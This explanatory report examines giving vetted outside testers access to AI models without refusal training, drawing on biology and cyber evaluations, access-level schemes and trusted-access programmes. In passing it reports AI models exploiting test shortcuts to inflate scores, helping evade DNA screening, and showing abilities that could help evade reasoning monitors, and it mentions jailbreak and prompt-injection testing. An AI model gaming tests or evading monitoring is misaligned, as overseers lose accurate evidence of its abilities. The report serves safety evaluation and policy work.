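# Giving vetted safety testers access to AI models without refusal training

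## What a model without refusal training is and who tests it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject, including some whose answers could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train the models to refuse such requests. This protects the public but hinders safety testing, because a tester who gets a refusal learns very little about what the model could have done. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, therefore make versions that do not refuse and let some outsiders test them. Whether companies should do this, for whom and under what controls matters more as the models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

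### Where refusals come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a program feeds a very large body of text through a network of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). The network predicts the next fragment of text, and the program slightly adjusts the numbers after each error. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It has learned chemistry, programming and virology, among other subjects, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of answering.

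Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then has it write its own, which people or other models score, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. **Refusal training** is the part of this stage in which the developer includes harmful requests and gives higher scores to responses that decline them. After enough rounds, the model also declines harmful requests it did not see in training. Refusal training mainly changes when the model uses the knowledge it gained in pretraining, and is not designed to remove that knowledge.

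Companies publish little about how they do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the long safety document that accompanies a release, covers post-training in a few lines. The stated aim is an assistant that behaves according to the company's "constitution", a statement of the values Claude should have. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards as they appear, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version.

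A refusal can be partial. In August 2025 OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced a method that trains models to give safe answers, instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to decline. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for July 4th or building explosives, and the question reads the same either way. A model trained on safe completions can give the safe part of the answer and leave out the rest. OpenAI still tests for this behaviour, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it.

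Partial answers are harder for a tester to interpret than flat refusals, because an answer that omits the decisive detail looks much like one from a model that does not know it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related case. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, asked an early variant of OpenAI's model to help get dangerous sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers run on their orders. In some runs, the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping.

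Refusals can also come from pretraining, because safety measures that developers add at that stage affect how often the finished model declines. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) used a judge model to sort replies to harmless requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. Models that had received the safety measures earlier in pretraining complied with more of these requests. A model that skips refusal training in post-training may therefore still be affected by safety measures from pretraining, so a tester has reason to ask what the developer did in both stages.

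### Protections outside the model

A public product has further layers around the model. The most important for testing is the **safeguard classifier**, a separate program that checks what users send or what the model writes. When it detects a dangerous subject, it may block the exchange or hand it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications a query flagged for cybersecurity goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one flagged for biology goes to Opus 5. A user can therefore receive a fluent answer that is not evidence of how Fable would respond.

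Account checks establish who is asking and let a company relax its classifiers for people whose work it has verified. A company can also monitor stored conversations for misuse, and Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default for this purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar layered defence, with blocking safeguards and monitoring on top of the model's own training. During research, OpenAI also uses sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what a model can reach.

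A company can switch off one of these layers, such as a classifier, for a single account without changing the model. Refusal training changes the model's own parameters, so the company has to make another version of the model to remove it. The term **reduced-safeguard configuration** covers both cases and means any set-up with fewer protections than the public product.

### Four kinds of access that are easily confused

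A **helpful-only model** is a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives nearly the same definition and adds that the company produces this behaviour through post-training, so the model is a finished assistant and not a base model. Usage varies slightly. Anthropic describes its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards at all, while its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". A model with this label may therefore still decline some requests, and testers would do well to measure how often it does.

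A refusal-trained model with its classifiers off differs from a model without refusal training, and SecureBio's results show that the difference can be large and hard to predict. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model. In the DNA-screening test, the "railfree" variant, which had neither biological classifiers nor biological safeguards in the model itself, refused no requests, while the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. The first variant with only the classifiers off refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also with the classifiers off, which refused every request. A reader who knows only that the classifiers were off therefore can't tell whether the tester saw what the model can do.

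Companies also sell less restricted products to approved professionals through "trusted access" programmes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model: anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for a life-sciences model, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" alongside safeguards on the model's behaviour.

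Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 has had refusal training, but approved customers are exempt from some of the classifiers. In the company's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and for a test of covert influence campaigns the company used a separate helpful-only variant. Mythos is easy to mistake for a model without refusal training, partly because of how Anthropic describes it. One passage in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as having "no safeguards", while others call its safeguards "more permissive".

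The fourth kind of access is to the weights or internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth:

- Black-box access lets a tester send requests and read the outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on data of the tester's choosing (fine-tuning).
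- White-box access opens the internal states and training signals in full.

Helpful-only models and switched-off classifiers both fall under black-box access in this scheme, because the tester can still see only text while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. A developer can also provide white-box access without handing over a copy, either through a controlled interface or on its own premises. The categories overlap in one place, because fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed. A tester with unrestricted fine-tuning may therefore be able to make something close to a helpful-only model without asking for one.

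To illustrate the differences, suppose a company treats explosives as a restricted subject, and someone planning a July 4th display asks for the ignition energy of a firework. The responses below are hypothetical.

| Set-up | State of the safeguards | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Refusal training and classifiers both active | General safety advice without the figure, or a block if a classifier flags the question |
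| Refusal-trained model, classifiers off | Refusal training only | No block, but the model may still hold back the figure |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | Neither | The figure |
| Product for approved professionals, here a pyrotechnics firm | Refusal training active, classifiers relaxed for this field | Probably the figure, though a plainly malicious request would still meet a refusal |
| Access to weights or internals | Depends on the version supplied | At first the same as that version gives; the tester can then retrain the model, or look inside it for signs that it holds the answer |

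### Who the outside testers are

An outside tester is a person or organisation, public or private, that assesses a model and does not belong to its developer. The best-known government-run tester is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI uses configurations with reduced safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI switched off the provider's cyber safeguards in a security test that included Anthropic's Mythos 5.

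Specialist non-profits focus on particular dangers. METR, for example, studies how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release, using an interface to the model and some information from Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement. Contractors do similar work as a business. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI and published its findings. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and some decline it, so payment does not cleanly separate non-profits from contractors.

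Academics are the loosest group of testers. One is Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who co-authored the access scheme above and argued in earlier work that black-box access is too shallow for a rigorous audit. University researchers can study models that anyone may download, but without an agreement they can study the leading companies' closed models only through the public products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant more access, they typically use individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

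### Three answers, and a comparison

One option is for the company to test its helpful-only model itself, while outsiders wait to test the public version after release. This minimizes the number of people with access to the helpful-only model and takes little staff time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both advantages, but point out that the public version's safeguards can hide how capable the model is, and that dangers found after release can't inform the decision to release it. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's account of its own test results.

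Giving approved testers access is the middle course. Brundage and colleagues argue for a broad form of this, in which independent auditors get "deep, secure access" to what a company does not publish, much as financial auditors do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme partly because the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

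Wide access would let researchers in general work with models that do not refuse. More people would test the models, and no company would choose its own examiners, but admitting more people would raise the chance of admitting someone with bad intentions. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower measure, targeted safe harbours, which would give legal protection to good-faith safety research that follows established practice. A safe harbour would protect people who test models they can already use, but it would not require any company to supply a helpful-only model. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, has in effect chosen wide access, since users can try to train the refusals away themselves.

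Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens faced this choice long before AI companies did. Scientists cannot develop a vaccine or a diagnostic test for a disease without working on the organism that causes it, but the same organism can be used as a weapon. The United States took the middle course with the Federal Select Agent Program, which is based on the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs the program for agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service runs it for those that threaten animals and crops. The program regulates the possession, use and transfer of several dozen pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. Its rules cover people,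 institutions and the material itself, and an AI company must also consider all three before it gives testers access to a helpful-only model. The comparison is weakest for the material, because a laboratory has to hold a pathogen to study it, whereas a tester can use a model that stays on the developer's servers and take away only text.

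## Deciding whether a test needs a model that does not refuse

The argument for giving testers a model that does not refuse (a "helpful-only" model) is that refusals hide part of what a model can do, and some attackers may get past them. A test of the refusing model can then miss a dangerous ability that an attacker could use, which is a **false negative**. Many tests would give the right answer without a helpful-only model. Because that version is the most open to misuse, a tester should ask for it only when the test would otherwise give a wrong answer.

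### How refusals lower a score

Suppose a model could solve 60 of a tester's 100 tasks. It refuses 40 tasks at random and solves 60% of the 60 it attempts, so the tester records 36 passes. When refusals are random, the recorded score is the true score multiplied by the share of tasks the model attempts, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the company had decided to add protections to any model that scored above 50%, it would release this one without them.

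If refusals were random, the tester could correct the score by leaving out the refused tasks, since 36 passes in 60 attempts again gives 60%. SecureBio publishes scores corrected this way. But refusal training makes a model decline dangerous requests in particular, so this correction fails. Suppose 40 of the 100 tasks are dangerous, and the model could solve 30 of them and 30 of the 60 harmless ones. If it refuses every dangerous task and no others, the refusal rate is still 40%, and the corrected score is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The model could solve 75% of the dangerous tasks, which are the reason for the test, but the tester has no evidence about them.

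Refusals disrupt long tasks more, because one refusal can end the whole attempt. If a task takes ten steps and the model has a 10% chance of refusing at each, it gets through all ten without refusing only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

A refusal rate of 40% is realistic for some tests. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a filter blocked 40% of all tasks before they reached the model, and the model declined another 20%. That benchmark exists to study refusals, so its tasks probably provoke more of them than an ordinary test of biological skill would. Switching off the filter would also recover less than the full 40%, since the model might decline some of the requests the filter had blocked.

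A score of 36% can still accurately measure what someone gets by putting the tasks plainly to the public product. It becomes a false negative when a company reads it as the limit of the model's ability and attackers can get around the refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get around them: tricking the public product, retraining the model through a fine-tuning service the company sells, and stealing the parameters.

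Companies have made the first of these harder but not impossible. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, on the company's own set of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and the newer Astra refused 91.5%. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

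### Biology tests with and without refusals

Two SecureBio reports from 2026 show which tests refusals distort. In April, SecureBio tested pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5 for a week. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters, but the model kept its refusal training. That training made almost no difference on several question-and-answer tests. The later snapshot refused none of the 322 questions in a test of practical virology and 0.1% of the questions in a test on especially worrying human pathogens. It outscored every human expert who had taken either test. A model without refusal training would have added little on tests like these.

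Tests that gave GPT-5.5 software tools and a job with several steps went differently. It fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at SecureBio's DNA-screening evasion task. It also refused often on most of nine protein-design tasks, leaving so few runs that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. In one protein-design task, the model stated a refusal in every run but then researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the original criteria. Testers who score such runs as failures understate the model's capability, and discarding the runs leaves them with less data.

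Refusals also make it hard to rank models. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in the pathogen test but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. That may reflect greater knowledge, or the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest.

For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only ("railfree") variant. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright, as did other companies' leading models. The railfree version of the same snapshot set a new high score, finding a known way past one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts.

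A tester with access only to the launch candidate would have learned nothing about the model's ability to beat the screening. That tester would also have missed a reassuring finding, because SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. SecureBio could learn both things because the model's refusals had been removed.

### Cybersecurity tests

In cybersecurity too, switching off the filters can leave a model's refusals almost unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions answered requests for advanced security work in OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them. The same model without its system-level cyber guardrails answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, answered 95%. These percentages count answers of any quality, so they show how often each version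 answered but little about its skill. They suggest that nearly all of the refusals came from the model's training.

AISI's largest recent test used models with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results from Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network that a tester attacks for practice. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak point for the model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

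In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. The paper notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, that no security team was defending the network, and that the result does not show that a member of the public could do the same with the released product.

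AISI ran these tests with safeguards off, so they do not measure how much of the models' ability refusals would have hidden. This matters little for the two Astra models, because their successful break-ins show that they have the skill. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have kept its trained refusals if AISI turned off only its filters. A reader would want to know how many of its runs ended in a refusal before attributing its failures to a lack of skill.

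OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and AISI said its results supported this rating. Once a company has acknowledged that a model is dangerous, an outside test of the model's ability is less likely to change the decision, though it can still estimate what an attack would cost. A false negative does the most damage when the company says the model lacks the ability and leaves out protections for that reason.

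### Testing before and after safeguards

AISI asked for this kind of access in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that year, lists what an outside tester needs: a helpful-only version alongside the version the company will release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model. A year later, Bowen and colleagues found that outside testers were still working mainly with the safeguarded versions.

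Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results for the model both with and without refusal training, because each result affects how to interpret the other. If a model has no dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, a company can probably release it in any form, including open weights. If it has no dangerous abilities but refuses poorly, it may be safe for now, but the company should fix the refusals before it builds a stronger model. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be fit for release through a controlled interface, provided the company keeps the parameters secure. A dangerous model that refuses poorly is not ready for any release.

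They tried the scheme on four models of the time. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions related to weapons, worded blandly enough that the models almost never refused them. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a separate safety program marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on the chemistry, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of the unsafe requests, while GPT-4o complied with 50%. With a danger line at 60%, the scheme would let OpenAI release o1 through an interface but would hold GPT-4o back, despite their similar chemistry scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied about as rarely as o1. With the line at 80%, all four would count as safe enough to release.

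The study is weaker evidence for outside access than its title suggests. The researchers had no helpful-only versions of these four models, so they could not measure how much ability the refusals hid, and they present their numbers as an illustration. The study even shows that testers can use multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge without such a version. That method is limited, because choosing the right answer from a list is very different from planning and carrying out a dangerous project.

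OpenAI came closer to realistic projects when it gave a panel of biology experts helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer, and asked them to try complete scenarios of their own design. The experts scored how much the guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also marked where the model gave usable help with individual steps and where it gave only a summary. OpenAI included the exercise in its pre-release assessment of both models. An expert's guess about what a novice could do is a poor substitute for watching novices try, but the panel could hardly have made even that guess with a model that refuses, since a complete scenario may stop at the first step the model declines.

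### Matching the version to the question

OpenAI sorts the claims a test can support into three kinds: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with another model. Only a test of what a model can do may need a helpful-only model. The table applies this distinction to some common questions.

| Question | Version to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the model can do? | Helpful-only, or classifiers off if the model itself rarely refuses | Refusals would lower the score |
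| What would an attacker gain by defeating the safeguards? | Helpful-only | The attacker would face few refusals or none |
| Do the safeguards stop harmful requests? | The deployed version, with every layer active | Removing a layer changes the thing under test |
| How does the released model treat ordinary users? | The deployed version | Ordinary users get this version |
| Which layer does the work? | All of these versions, on the same tasks | The differences between them show what each layer adds |
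| Is one model more capable than another? | The same set-up for both, with refusals counted | Unequal refusals distort the ranking |

Using the wrong version can also spoil a test of safeguards. SecureBio's BioTIER is a set of prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten major developers, whose scores on the prompts they should refuse differed by more than 90 percentage points. When SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.5 with the classifiers off, it could not draw a clear conclusion about how the public product would behave. It instead tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after the limited release, and the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Testing a helpful-only version would not have revealed this weakness. SecureBio therefore asks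 developers for two kinds of snapshot, one as close as possible to the deployed set-up and one without safety filters or safety fine-tuning.

A tester can often find out with little effort whether a capability test needs the riskier helpful-only model, by running the test on the deployed model first and counting the refusals. If there are almost none, as in the virology test, the tester can rely on the score. If the deployed model shows the dangerous ability despite some refusals, the tester has already answered the main question, though perhaps not how far the ability goes. The case for a helpful-only model is strongest when the deployed model scores low and refuses often, and the company intends to rely on the low score.

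Removing refusals corrects only one source of error. A tester who gives the model poor tools or too little computing time will still underestimate its abilities. In an AISI cyber test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some of them by exploiting shortcuts in the test, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends reporting how many results were affected by refusals, and testers should report the same count when they use a helpful-only model.

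### The access levels AL1 to AL3

After choosing a version of the model, a tester still has to agree with the company on what comes with it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes the previous level's model access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
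| AL1 | Text in and text out, including helpful-only variants, snapshots from training, written reasoning and classifiers the tester can switch off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds unrestricted fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the classifiers' responses | Adds the company's test methods in detail and the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
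| AL3 | Adds full access to internal states, training signals and classifiers | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full test reports | More than 20 business days | The largest jumps, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels correspond to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues place helpful-only access at AL1, which makes it part of the minimum that companies following the code should offer. This is their interpretation, and others are possible. After a release, the code requires companies to give outside monitors access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. The authors reason that giving the same access before release would carry similar risks and costs, so companies probably need to provide it then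 too.

The minimum includes time because testers need it to adapt their methods, rerun failed tests and draw out a model's full capabilities. Outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company could provide a helpful-only model and still fall short of AL1 by allowing too little time. The authors know of no outside tester who has used the full white-box access of AL3 on a closed model, but they believe leading companies could offer AL2 today.

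The access level numbers can mislead a company deciding how strictly to control access. They rise with how deeply a tester can examine the model, and much of the added danger at the higher levels is that trade secrets leak or someone reconstructs the model. A tester can already misuse the answers at AL1, where a helpful-only model will answer harmful requests in plain text. Compared with that tester, one who sees word probabilities from a model that still refuses may learn more about how the company built it but get less help with a weapon.

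### Whether outsiders need the access themselves

A company could run these tests on its own helpful-only model and ask outsiders to check the method. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. Anyone would be able to retrain that model, so OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. Over several weeks, outside assessors read the test records and recommended changes. OpenAI published a list of the changes it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest. It asked for a review instead of independent tests because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skills to run them.

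That reason applies much less to questioning a large model than to retraining one. SecureBio didn't need its own training infrastructure to find what GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals had hidden, because OpenAI supplied the finished variant. Reviewers can also spot a bad method but may not notice that the company left out a test. This was less of a problem for gpt-oss, because outsiders can run their own tests on an open-weight model after release, whereas a closed model's helpful-only version stays with the company. Reviewing the method is a reasonable substitute when a test is too large for outsiders to run. Otherwise, it works better as an addition to their own tests.

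Another objection is that a helpful-only version may differ in ability from the model the company releases, because the extra training needed to make it could damage some skills or sharpen others. Bowen and colleagues found that helpful-only versions of open-weight Llama 3 models refused much less and kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a model could keep its factual knowledge and still get worse at long, complicated work.

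Testers can reduce the uncertainty by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty, which neither will refuse, and comparing the scores. The developer can also help by making the helpful-only version from the snapshot it plans to release, as OpenAI did for SecureBio with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, the result applies to an attacker who has removed the refusals completely. Someone who only works around the public product's refusals may get less consistent help, so the helpful-only score is better treated as a cautious upper estimate for that case.

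Skilled testers can sometimes get similar evidence from a model that refuses, but this takes testing time, and when it fails they cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the refusals are hiding it. The rise in Astra's refusals to 91.5% suggests that these attempts will fail more often as safeguards improve, even though the abilities hidden by the refusals are growing.

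## What laboratories now give outside testers and approved professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic let some outsiders use models with fewer protections than the public product. Safety testers work under individual agreements, usually for a short period around a release. Security professionals and scientists apply to standing programmes, some of which publish their entry rules. These programmes grew quickly in 2026, but they are poorly suited to most of the questions safety testers ask, although they come closer to meeting testers' needs in cybersecurity than in biology. A company could still cite them as proof that outsiders already see what its models can do.

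The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that its members often differ in what they want from outside assessments and how they run them. The comparison below covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show what Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI do.

### What testers received

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors the model it plans to release. It provides a helpful-only version or confidential information when a test requires it. Its cybersecurity and biosafety testers have worked with models with and without safety measures. Several other organisations could read the model's raw written reasoning to look for scheming and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI also agreed not to retain testers' data where they needed this.

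Anthropic also makes helpful-only versions, but the clearest examples of their use come from its own tests. For instance, Anthropic ran a helpful-only Opus 5 through a simulated influence campaign and judged the model well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. AISI used a different set-up to test Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 43 times without the cyber safeguards that come with the public model, Fable 5.

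The table lists the main 2026 tests for which the version is at least partly known.

| Model | Outside tester | Version tested | Who published the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Biological filters off, refusal training active | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Launch candidate and a helpful-only variant | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI (how well humans can monitor the model) | Raw reasoning visible, state of safeguards unclear | OpenAI |
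| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Safeguards active | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI (attacks on a simulated network) | Cyber safeguards off | AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Several variants, from no biological safeguards to the full production set | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | Public model's cyber safeguards off | Anthropic and AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Interface to the model, state of safeguards unclear | METR |

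SecureBio's work for OpenAI is the only case here in which an outsider clearly had a model without refusals. Anthropic may also supply one, since the state of the safeguards in METR's test is unclear. METR had also tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with the company's own view that the model remained well below human engineers at AI research. Refusals may matter little in a test like that, because a model would decline few of the tasks.

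OpenAI gave Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards active. Gray Swan needed them on to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that a model working for another person will follow them. On a set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

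OpenAI's biology tests of Astra show how much uncertainty refusals can leave. The company counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper limit on the model's knowledge. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63% as marked and 90% with refusals and partial answers counted as correct. The warning line, based on the experts' most common answers, was 80%, so Astra's real ability could be above or below it.

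On two other tests, the adjustment did not move Astra across the threshold. Astra scored 56% on a virology test, or 63% adjusted, against a threshold of 31%. It scored 41% on a test of laboratory protocols, or 45% adjusted, against a threshold of 54%. Refusals therefore decided the result on one of the three tests. The gap between raw and adjusted scores was harmless this time because OpenAI was already treating Astra as highly capable in biology. It would matter more for a company that wanted to argue that its model was below the threshold, and testing a helpful-only version is the obvious way to narrow it.

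Having tested a company's earlier models does not guarantee access to its later ones. AISI tested Anthropic's models before release until September, when the company launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations did get the model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a *Politico* report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request reportedly covered models launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has not lost all access to OpenAI's models.

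### How long testers get

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Among the few cases known from 2026, SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says only that AISI had "a limited amount of testing time" to study how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. These few cases can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that testing periods have grown longer as models have advanced. The periods with a stated length are all shorter than the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose, which is 20 business days, or four working weeks.

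A short test can miss abilities like those AISI found in Astra. AISI tested whether people could still catch the model misbehaving by reading its reasoning. Without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take a person under four minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%. AISI concluded that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

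AISI did not directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor while carrying out a task. It was also unable to complete its agentic evaluations, in which a model takes actions over many steps. Refusals interfere most with this kind of test, so a tester who receives a helpful-only model for just a few days may have to give up the work for which that model is most useful.

### Programmes for security professionals

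Safeguards have trouble with security work because a defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious often has to write the same code as an attacker. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that demonstrate a flaw by using it. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems can also pause work that looks like an attack, and that business customers get the model only after an administrator switches it on.

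OpenAI serves verified defenders through Trusted Access for Cyber and a programme called Daybreak. At Astra's launch in September, OpenAI planned to expand Daybreak so that vetted security teams could use a version that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests. Approved defenders already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier model of this kind.

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that secure widely used software. In June it released its most capable model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went first to Glasswing members, in collaboration with the US government.

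In August, Anthropic also added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product, promised it for partners' defence tools and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). A customer who uses the model through such a product may receive repaired code without being able to instruct the model freely.

Since October, organisations and individuals have been able to apply for direct use through the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The scheme has three tiers, each including recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The middle tier covers penetration testing, in which a security team, with the owner's permission, attacks a system to find its weak points.

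| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Security teams, open-source maintainers, bug hunters, individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and in-house attack teams | Teams with authority to attack systems such as power grids or flight software |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised attacks, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
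| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main security conditions | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Stronger login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present | None |

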